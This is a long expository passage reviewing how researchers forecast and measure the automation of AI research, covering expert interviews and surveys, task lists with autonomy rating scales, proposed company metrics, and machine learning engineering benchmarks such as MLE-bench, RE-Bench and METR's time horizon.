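According to Field, 12 of the 21 participants who gave a clear answer expected AI to reach the level of human researchers if current scaling trends continued. The other nine expected major obstacles, such as a need for breakthroughs in memory or creativity. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics were more divided, with one professor seeing no obstacle.

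Participants offered three explanations for the difference. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies. Company employees also see new models before the public does and watch them exceed expectations. Finally, companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academic culture, by contrast, may discourage predictions of rapid progress. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI at increasing speed, risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

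A later survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between Anthropic's staff and US workers. More than half of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to do at least four fifths of their current job by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know more about AI, chose to work on it and do jobs that suit it unusually well, but the survey does not show how much each of these contributes to the gap.

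The counts from the 25 interviews are approximate. Field alone developed the categories from the transcripts, and nobody repeated the work to check the numbers. The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify participants' positions for the charts, giving it one anonymized transcript at a time. The paper reports in one passage that one participant rejected the possibility that AI could keep improving itself, and in another that two did. A difference such as 11 mentions of computing power against five of data is probably real, but a difference of one or two would mean little.

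### Forecasts for single tasks and whole jobs

Surveys can reach far more researchers than interviews can, but they collect less information from each one. In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 of them, 15% of those with working email addresses. Each participant made forecasts for four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded AI labs could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

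Several tasks came from AI research. The combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028, and to replicate a published machine learning paper by about 2035. Participants expected it to take longer before AI could produce a machine learning paper of its own or do the whole job of an AI researcher.

The gap between the forecasts for replicating a paper and for doing the whole job is not a reliable measure of how much harder the job is, because the survey produced an even larger gap between two very similar questions. One group of participants forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group forecast the same for every occupation, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two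 dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of almost 70 years. Before answering, respondents asked about occupations had made forecasts for four specific jobs, including AI researcher, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that AI would take over. This may have drawn their attention to difficult cases. People may also think a job involves more than its list of tasks, such as the context and personal dealings that Manning describes.

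The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. When participants were asked for the year in which AI would reach a 50% chance of doing every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they were asked for the probability for certain fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away. The researchers averaged over both versions to get a single date, but this does not remove the disagreement.

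These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected AI to do every task had already moved 13 years earlier. The forecast for automating the work of AI researchers also moved earlier between 2016 and 2023, while those for surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople moved later. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and the subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

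### Why experts read the same evidence differently

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

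The workshop report describes four such ideas. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the research, and the gain in productivity grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. In the second, AI also takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement becomes so hard to find that progress levels off. The third is Amdahl's law, in which tasks that are hard to automate limit the overall speed of research. In the fourth, people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do, so research may go very fast but still needs people.

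If a company announced that AI now wrote all its code, supporters of all four ideas could take it as confirmation. They disagree about what happens next. The sceptics at the workshop argued that AI has so far taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so faster progress on those tasks only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Believers in rapid progress treated obstacles as temporary. For example, AI models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard in 2025. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame the software that connected the model to the computer and expect a quick improvement.

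Comparing studies by task names alone can be misleading. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into scientists' work, such as forming hypotheses and setting priorities, and engineers' work, such as coding and fixing bugs. They then sort the categories from a small interview study, which match Owen's, into these two groups, assigning "designing experiments" to scientists and "analyzing results" to engineers. But in Owen's study, designing experiments includes writing and debugging code, which participants considered easier to automate, and analyzing results is one of the two tasks they considered harder to automate.

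The report also divides the work into four levels of roughly increasing difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and strategy and leadership. It identifies no benchmarks for the top two levels and warns that clear evidence of progress there may come only shortly before full automation. In the meantime, it suggests tracking how fast AI moves up the levels and how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. The split in computing power would show how far the company's managers trust AI's judgment.

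In an August 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, METR looked for evidence that might settle the argument. It questioned eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events in general. They estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

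Effective compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much computing power to reach a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The specialists gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. When both groups supposed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. Supposing that AI had beaten people at RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, made little difference, because many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. One participant also doubted that RE-Bench captured novelty and open-ended planning, and cited Owen's interviews as evidence that these matter, so the studies are not fully independent.

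The month-long projects may not resolve the deadlock at the workshop, because participants were only predicting how they would change their minds. When AI succeeds at such projects, a sceptic could still decide that they were easier to describe and check than real research. Participants also disagreed about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median for each event was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%, and assuming a tripling of AI progress did not close the gap.

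The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the pilot to illustrate how experts disagree about the acceleration of AI research. It is suitable for that, but 18 people are too few to establish the probabilities. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more.

### Who took part, and when

The interviewers mostly spoke to people they could reach easily. Forethought found all five participants through existing professional contacts and thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Field and colleagues found ten of their 25 participants through contacts and recommendations, although they asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them. Another seven came from searches for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", so the sample contains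 many people who had already thought about the question. The large survey avoids this problem by inviting almost everyone who had published in certain venues, but 85% did not answer.

Most of the questions were also about situations that nobody had experienced, such as how long a project would take with 30 copies of every colleague. The estimates in the table for the same change sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more.

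Forecasts of AI progress have also been inaccurate, usually because they were too cautious. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on METR's pilot, asked a panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the test's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

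Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is some evidence that people inside the companies predict AI progress better, although anyone who always predicts rapid progress would also have looked accurate over those 18 months.

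The tripling that METR asked about now looks more likely. By November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, found this so unexpected that they all now forecast that AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

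When opinions change this fast, it helps to ask the same questions again. AI Impacts repeats its survey, but each of the interview studies was done only once. Field proposes that the US government regularly interview researchers at the leading companies, with their names withheld, to learn what they see and expect before the public does.

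## Epoch AI's 2026 task list and its 0 to 5 scale

In June 2026, Denain, Kwon and Ho listed over sixty tasks that people do at leading AI companies and rated how much of each task current AI does. They were trying to cover the whole job, whereas an interview study covers only the tasks its participants bring up.

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research usually extend the trend of something measurable. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, used effective compute. The *AI 2027* scenario used METR's "time horizon", the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Denain, Kwon and Ho wanted to improve these forecasts. They think both measures miss too much. Nobody knows how much effective compute AI would need to match the best human researchers. And an AI system that can fine-tune a small language model may still be unable to coordinate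 five projects at once in a codebase of a million lines, with no clear test of success.

A task list would make these measures easier to interpret, though it would not replace them. When a benchmark score rises, a reader could look up which parts of the job the benchmark covers and which it leaves out.

### From six categories to single tasks

The list has six categories that follow the research cycle: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. In the sparse attention project, choosing the idea would roughly fall under Decide, planning the experiment under Design, writing the code under Build, retraining the model under Run, interpreting the scores under Analyze and writing up the results under Communicate. Each category contains subcategories, which contain tasks.

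Categories and subcategories have their own inputs and outputs. For Run, the input might be a benchmark with all the software needed to use it, and the output a set of final results. Run has three subcategories:

- **Monitoring runs:** watching training runs and tests in progress, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course.
- **Hardware infrastructure operations:** keeping large groups of chips healthy, busy and quick to recover from failures.
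- **Inference reliability engineering:** keeping finished models stable and fast while customers use them.

None of Owen's eight tasks resembles the last of these. Some people would not call it research, but it takes up engineers' time at the companies that do the research.

The tasks listed under monitoring runs are about as specific as catching a problem while a run is in progress. Suppose the model's error rate jumps on the fourth day of retraining in the sparse attention project. Someone has to notice, work out whether the cause is bad data, a faulty chip or a bug, and restart the run from a copy saved before the jump. If nobody notices for two days, the project's eight chips waste 384 processor-hours. A simple program can raise the alarm, but finding the cause takes much more skill, and a single rating for both would hide that difference.

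Some teams already give much of this work to AI. *ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents helped the team build a small open language model. The agents start experiments, monitor them, diagnose failures from the logs and adjust the settings without a person stepping in. In one case, agents studied how data moved through the team's storage system and changed the training software to suit it, which made training substantially faster.

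### The scale

Denain, Kwon and Ho rate every task from 0 to 5. The table gives illustrative examples of how the scale applies to the retraining run.

| Rating | How much of the task AI does | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The researcher watches the run without AI |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text; the work and the person doing it stay the same | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
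| 2 | Assists: it speeds up or improves parts of the task, but a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything | AI writes a script that flags strange values, and the researcher checks the script and handles the alarms |
| 3 | Collaborates: it does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI reads the logs after a failure and writes a fix, and the researcher decides whether to use it and when to restart |
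| 4 | Leads: it does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result | Asked to keep the run healthy, AI watches it and handles failures, and the researcher reads its reports and sometimes overrules it |
| 5 | Works autonomously from start to finish, with little or no human involvement | The researcher starts the run and comes back for the finished model |

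The newsletter post includes the ratings for monitoring runs as a sample, and a companion document contains the full set. The post gives no category averages or overall score.

An average rating would be hard to interpret anyway, because the steps on the scale are not equal. Two tasks rated 3 average the same as one rated 1 and one rated 5, but a researcher still closely directs both tasks rated 3, while AI has taken over the task rated 5 and barely contributes to the one rated 1.

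The ratings also don't measure how much time people save. At level 4 a person still approves the result, and the interviews showed that approving it can take as long as doing the work. So a task could move from 3 to 4 without the researcher finishing any sooner.

### Where to divide a task

Denain, Kwon and Ho split a task when they thought AI would plausibly automate some parts of it much earlier than others. Splitting tasks avoids the middling ratings that O\*NET's broad tasks would get, and it would have prevented the confusion over "designing experiments" in Toner and colleagues' report.

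Epoch AI divided tasks that require research taste more finely than others, because people disagree about how well AI will do them. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, a way of improving a model after its main training. Two people who disagree about taste in general might agree about this decision, or at least find out where they differ.

Denain, Kwon and Ho also considered arranging the tasks by stage of model development, with separate groups for pre-training (the main training), post-training and inference (running the finished model). They decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code would appear in several groups, and other tasks would fit into none. Real training can also be much messier than pre-training followed by post-training. They do not rule out this arrangement for other purposes.

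One weakness of the splitting rule is that it relies on the forecasts the list is supposed to improve. Someone who expects AI to learn to detect training problems and learn to diagnose them at about the same time would see no reason to separate the two tasks.

This matters because one proposed use of the list is to track the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. Suppose a list has 60 tasks, of which 20 require taste, and AI has automated only the other 40. The automated fraction is two thirds. If a revision splits each of the 20 into two, the list has 80 tasks and the fraction falls to half, although AI can do the same work as before. Tracking the fraction over time therefore requires keeping the list fixed or recalculating the earlier figures after every revision.

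The fraction would also give a task that takes ten minutes a month the same weight as one that takes half the week. If AI fully automated 30 of 60 tasks, and those tasks took 10% of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.11 times. If they took 80% of the time, the limit would be five times. To estimate the speed-up from the ratings, someone would also need to know how many hours each task takes.

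### Sources and caveats

The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and earlier work inspired its categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an online glossary entry, wrongly lists interviews with AI researchers as one of the sources, which makes the list look like a second round of evidence from them. Owen gave feedback on the post, though, so his study and the list are not entirely independent. The post appeared in a newsletter for informal opinion pieces, which don't necessarily represent the views of Epoch AI as a whole.

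Denain, Kwon and Ho call the list a first attempt and the ratings "quite subjective". They ask readers to report missing tasks and poor descriptions, and they expect to rate the tasks again as AI improves.

They also warn that some human tasks may disappear without AI learning to do them. Researchers write memos to tell colleagues what an experiment found, but AI systems might share their results in some other way. A low rating for memo writing would then be a poor measure of how close AI research is to full automation. New tasks may appear as well, such as checking the work of a large team of agents. Anyone using the ratings to predict an intelligence explosion would first have to work out which tasks AI needs to master.

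AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. For example, a company with enough chips might have AI test hundreds of ideas when a human team would have had to choose among them. Research could then speed up even if the tasks under Decide kept low ratings. Epoch AI would then have to redesign the list, since its categories describe how people work today.

Epoch AI suggests several uses for the task list that do not depend on Epoch's own ratings. Researchers could report how much AI helps them with each task. Companies could sort records of their staff's AI use by task, such as "writing experiment code", while protecting privacy. AI developers could use the same task names when they describe what a new model can do, which would make their reports easier to compare. At least one company, Anthropic, now publishes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, in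 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### Four activities and fourteen metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which Kwon also co-wrote, appeared three months before the list and used a much simpler division into four activities. It adapted these from the stages of Owen's research loop and counted creating datasets, which AI increasingly helps to generate, as part of designing experiments.

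They don't rate the activities, so four are enough for their purpose. They propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Five come from experiments, two come from staff surveys, and three monitor day-to-day research. The other four, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing, describe the organization.

One metric is how much staff say AI speeds up each kind of work. Their answers are easy to collect, but Chan and colleagues note that people may overestimate the gain while a tool is new, and later underestimate it as they come to expect more. People may also stop reporting gains on a task that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job, so the survey could miss the tasks where automation has succeeded most.

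Another metric is based on how researchers spend their time rather than on opinion. Software would record what is on their screens and sort it into categories. Eight categories cover ordinary research work, including meetings and reading papers, and three cover work with AI: giving it instructions, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI's code would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and it could not measure how tiring an hour of review is. Time use can also change because the company has changed its priorities. Many employees would object to being monitored.

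The record would still help check expert ratings. If experts raised their rating for debugging from 2 to 4 but researchers spent as long on it as before, either the rating was wrong or researchers were using the time for harder bugs.

Several of the other metrics concern mistakes and control, which a 0 to 5 rating leaves out. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how often AI's work contains defects, what AI may do without human approval and how much it influences major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. They would worry most if several of these changed together, for example if AI influenced more major decisions while its work contained more defects.

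### Academic research in eight stages

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, review AI tools for academic research in general. They divide the work into four phases and eight stages:

- **Creation:** generating ideas, reviewing the literature, coding and experiments, and making tables and figures.
- **Writing:** writing the paper.
- **Validation:** peer review, and the authors' replies and revisions.
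- **Dissemination:** turning the paper into posters, slides, videos and other formats.

Coding and experimentation together make up only one stage here, while half of the stages cover writing the paper and what comes after. The opposite emphasis makes sense for an AI company, because it can use a result without publishing it but cannot train a large model without keeping its chips running.

Kong and colleagues find a sharp boundary between the work AI can reliably help with and the work it can't reliably do on its own, and this boundary differs by stage of research. AI does best on structured tasks where it can consult sources or use tools and the result can be checked by something outside the model. It does much worse at producing new ideas, running research-level experiments and making scientific judgments. The failures also differ by stage. AI-generated ideas that look promising turn out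 weaker when someone tries them, and code runs but implements the wrong algorithm. AI reviewers write coherent reviews that are too lenient or easy to manipulate, and AI-written replies to reviewers promise changes to the paper that nobody makes.

In most of these cases the output looks finished, and the problem appears only when someone checks it. Kong and colleagues conclude that AI can produce research papers faster than anyone can verify them. They mention a system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. A reviewer who needed a full working day for each paper would take 100 working days to check them.

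They recommend that people remain in charge of judgment, experimental design and interpretation. Their review covers developments up to June 2026, and the line has probably moved since then. Their reason for drawing it there, that AI is more reliable where something can check its work, should hold for longer. That reason also suggests that a single stage often includes work on both sides of the line. The coding and experiments stage, for example, includes both routine code that a test can check and experiments that nobody has tried before, and Denain, Kwon and Ho's rule would separate the two.

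### How far expert raters agree

Denain, Kwon and Ho give one joint rating for each task, so their ratings don't show how much another group of experts would differ. *ZGCM-1* provides some evidence on this, because it prints all 99 ratings from nine core team members who each rated 11 kinds of task in their own project.

Their scale runs from 1 to 5. At level 1, AI helps with single steps. At level 2, it follows procedures people have specified, and at level 3, it manages routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4, it plans and carries out the work alone, towards goals people have set. At level 5, it also chooses the research goals.

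| Task | Range of ratings | Most common rating | Level the team agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 2–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data acquisition | 1–4 | 4 | 3 |
| Synthetic data generation | 3–4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model architecture design | 1–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning algorithm design | 1–3 | 2 | 2 |
| Experimentation and monitoring | 3–5 | 4 | 4 |
| Operator design (basic routines that run on the chips) | 3–4 | 4 | 3 |
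| Training and inference framework design | 2–3 | 3 | 3 |
| Resource platform management | 2–4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model evaluation | 1–4 | 4 | 3 |
| Deployment engineering | 2–4 | 4 | 4 |

The raters knew the same project and had the same written description of each level for each task, but some still disagreed widely. Seven gave model evaluation a 4, one gave it a 3 and one gave it a 1. The most generous rater gave every task at least a 3, while the strictest gave eight of the 11 tasks a 1 or a 2. For four tasks, most raters chose level 4 but the team settled on level 3.

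The nine raters agreed much more on which tasks AI does more of than on exact scores. All nine rated experimentation and monitoring above model architecture design. Expert ratings are therefore better evidence of how tasks rank than of any one task's exact level. If a different group rated Epoch AI's list next year and the scores rose by a point, the change could come entirely from the new raters. Having the same people rate the tasks again and publishing each person's ratings would both help.

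Even the order of the tasks depends on how the raters group the work. *ZGCM-1* puts planning experiments, watching them and analyzing the results into one category, "experimentation and monitoring". Owen's participants considered monitoring one of the easier tasks to automate and analysis one of the harder ones. A 4 for the whole category may mean that AI does both monitoring and analysis well, or that the raters were mostly thinking of monitoring.

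The same number also means different things on the two scales. If AI looked after training runs with no human help, Denain, Kwon and Ho would rate monitoring 5, but the *ZGCM-1* team would rate it 4 unless AI also decided what to research. Neither scale measures quality, and the paper notes that more autonomy does not necessarily bring better results. The *ZGCM-1* raters may also have been generous, because they were judging a way of working that they had built and were presenting as a strength of their project.

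Some of what makes a researcher useful may not fit on a task list. HumRRO, an organization that studies people at work, reviewed 19 prominent studies of AI's effects on jobs and found that most focused on tasks and paid less attention to collaborating, helping others and adapting to change. For example, a researcher at an AI company might notice that a colleague's failed experiment explains a strange result in her own. No task description would mention this, and the company would notice the loss only after the people who did it had left.

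Denain, Kwon and Ho suggest that benchmarks inside AI companies could provide better measurements for the tasks on the list than their own opinions. Benchmarks would work best for tasks whose results a program can score, such as making code faster or a model more accurate.

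## Benchmarks that score machine learning engineering with a number

In the best-known benchmarks for AI research, a program scores the work, so the results don't depend on who rates it. But people still choose which tasks to include and how to group them, so the benchmarks classify research work just as the task lists do.

### A research loop in 13 tasks

The four-stage research loop in Owen's study came from Huang, Vora and colleagues, the team behind MLAgentBench. To test AI agents on that loop, they concentrated on machine learning engineering in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*. The agent gets a dataset and a task description, and has to build a model that performs well.

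The published version, *MLAgentBench* (2024), has 13 tasks, ranging from improving a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an old and heavily used collection of small pictures, to recent research problems such as BabyLM, which is about training a language model on limited text. The agent can read and write files, run code and look at the output. An attempt succeeds if it improves on a simple starting solution by at least 10%. For example, if the starting solution had an error of 0.50, the agent would have to reduce it to 0.45 or less.

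The best agent used Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and succeeded 37.5% of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-known older datasets to 0% on recent competitions that may have appeared after the model's training. The model's training data probably included a lot about the older datasets, so its success on them may partly reflect memorization.

Each attempt goes through most of the loop but produces only one result, so the success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because of a bad idea or a bug in its code. Owen's division of the loop into eight tasks would separate these two failures. The first stage of the loop is also smaller, because Huang and colleagues had already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success. The agent only has to think of ways to improve the score.

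*FML-bench* (2025), a later benchmark with eight research tasks, criticizes MLAgentBench for mostly using tasks with a single file of code, whereas real research code has many files that depend on each other.

### Kaggle competitions

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is much larger. It contains 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. The competitions include predicting how mRNA vaccines break down and detecting ink in ancient scrolls.

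The team began with 5,673 finished competitions, removed those that Kaggle had not vetted carefully, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. Each competition had to require modern machine learning skills, have a description clear enough to work from, and have a score that a program could compute on OpenAI's own machines. At least two engineers from leading AI companies checked each one the team kept. The team chose 75 competitions for the benchmark and another seven for people to practise on while developing agents.

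They sorted the competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding time spent training models. The engineer would need less than two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for the other 15. They also labeled each competition by type of problem, such as classifying text or finding objects in images.

Neither of these labels corresponds to Owen's tasks. Nearly every competition involves writing a prototype, debugging it, watching it train and deciding what to try next, and none involves choosing a research question. A breakdown of scores by label could show whether an agent is better with text than with images, but not whether it is better at debugging than at planning.

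Agents had 24 hours and one graphics chip for each competition, while human contestants often have weeks. Each agent submitted a file of predictions. A tool let the agent check the file's format but did not score the predictions.

### From a raw result to a score

Kaggle gives gold, silver and bronze medals to the best teams, and OpenAI awards medals to agents by the same rules. In a competition with 1,500 teams, bronze goes to the top 10% (150 teams), silver to the top 5% (75 teams), and gold to the top ten plus 0.2% of the entrants (13 teams). An agent whose predictions would have come 100th gets bronze.

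The main score is the percentage of attempts that win a medal of any kind. In the example, an agent in 151st place gets the same zero as one whose file the grading program cannot read. Counting only medals makes the score easy to understand, but it hides any improvement that does not move an attempt from no medal to a medal.

OpenAI's o1-preview had the best result in the original tests, winning a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It used AIDE, software made for Kaggle competitions that repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose programs, which tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. Changing the software alone could change GPT-4o's score tenfold, so a score on such a benchmark measures the model and its software together.

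When OpenAI gave o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counted a medal on any of them, its score doubled to 34.1%. Giving GPT-4o more time helped less, raising its score from 8.7% after 24 hours to 11.8% after 100. A second graphics chip made no clear difference, and the team found no sign in the logs that the agent had tried to use it.

The logs also contain some evidence about individual tasks. Agents did well on competitions with well-known solutions but struggled to debug their code and recover from mistakes. They often overloaded the machine and rarely considered how long their code would take to run. Owen's participants expected debugging to be one of the easier tasks to automate, but they were forecasting the next five years, and these agents used models from 2024.

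RE-Bench, which METR released in the same year, has seven tasks in machine learning research engineering, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. The tasks have no end point, so experts had to get the best result they could in a fixed time.

METR later used these tasks in a larger study, which required scoring each result as a success or a failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the task is to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, from 3.0. Three experts reach 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, so the pass mark is 2.2. An agent that reaches 2.3 fails, even though it has made seven eighths of the experts' average improvement. Kwa and colleagues point out that this rule turned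 most of the models' partial progress on RE-Bench into zeros.

Other benchmarks give credit for partial progress. *MLRC-Bench*, which consists of seven research competitions that call for new methods, reports how much of the gap between a baseline solution and the best human participants an agent closes:

normalized score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline)

If the baseline scores 60 and the best human scores 80, an agent that scores 62 has closed 10% of the gap. The best agent in the study closed 9.3%, which would have earned no credit if passing had required matching the human score.

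Before a program can score a task, someone has to choose a measure, write the grading code, keep the test data away from the agent, find out how well people do and prevent cheating. To catch cheating, OpenAI compared agents' code with published solutions and used an AI model to search their logs for broken rules. Since the competitions are public, a model could also have learned the solutions in training, so the team rewrote all 75 descriptions to make them hard to recognize. GPT-4o did about as well with the new descriptions, winning medals in 8.4% of competitions compared with 8.5% for the originals, although later models may remember more.

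### Only checkable tasks get in

These requirements exclude much of AI research. In the sparse attention project, writing the first working code and making it faster could both become benchmark tasks, because a program can compare outputs and measure speed. Retraining the model takes 2,000 processor-hours, more than the 1,800 needed to run all 75 MLE-bench competitions once. Nobody could write a program to grade the choice of idea, because the researchers themselves would not know the right answer.

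Benchmarks that score machine learning engineering with a number cannot show whether being easy to check makes a task easier to automate, because they include almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. If scores double in a year, AI may have become better at research in general or only at research that a program can grade.

Benchmark developers acknowledge this limit. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues write that they selected competitions with clear problem statements, clean data and clear measures of success, while real AI research "often may not even have a clear problem statement". Choosing the data and the measure is part of the researcher's job. Kwa and colleagues say they designed their tasks to isolate a piece of work that someone can reliably finish within a time limit, so the tasks need much less background knowledge than a typical task midway through a large project. Chan, Padarath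 and colleagues, whose metrics for companies include benchmark results, warn that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and not producing research ideas and choosing among them.

To estimate how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR listed 16 ways in which real work tends to be messier than a benchmark task, such as unclear feedback, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each task one point for each of these features it had. The tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

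Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. But AI improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This is some evidence that AI is only slightly behind on messy work, but it is limited because even the messiest tasks in the study had a program to score them, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues up to 15 points.

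In November 2026 METR published new results, some of them on tasks without an automatic score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Over the same period, AI kept improving exponentially on some tasks that a program can check.

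This is closer to the comparison that the older benchmarks lack, and it supports the view that checkability matters. One likely reason is how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed, which works best if a program can recognize success. A program can do this for coding and mathematics, but not for choosing a research direction. Two tasks are little evidence, however, and they also differ from coding in other ways. To design a test that METR would find useful, for example, a model has to know what METR already has and needs.

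### Sorting tasks by length

The study by Kwa and colleagues was the first to use METR's time horizon, which sorts tasks by how long they take people instead of by kind of work. Of its 170 tasks, 66 were single steps of at most 30 seconds, 97 came from HCAST (a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours), and seven came from RE-Bench.

The examples give an idea of the range:

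| Time for a person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a financial program to run on graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times as fast |

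METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took an average of the successful attempts. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. As expected, agents failed more often on longer tasks, and METR fitted a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%. The number β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

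Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. For an eight-hour task, the formula then gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 480/59), or about 11%. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take an hour and sometimes succeeds at much longer ones.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. To find out what had improved, METR's contractors read the agents' work and classified 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. Recovering from errors is a large part of debugging, so these counts are more informative about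 Owen's list than the horizon is. But o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the two sets are hard to compare.

Sorting by length puts very different tasks and models on one scale, including models such as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that could not usefully take the same Kaggle competition. But the scale leaves out the kind of work. Two models could both have a horizon of ten hours when one is good at debugging and the other at writing fast code.

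The length of a task also depends on who does it. On some real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could count as a task of between 100 minutes and six hours. The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An AI company that treats a six-hour horizon as six hours of its own engineers' work may expect far too much.

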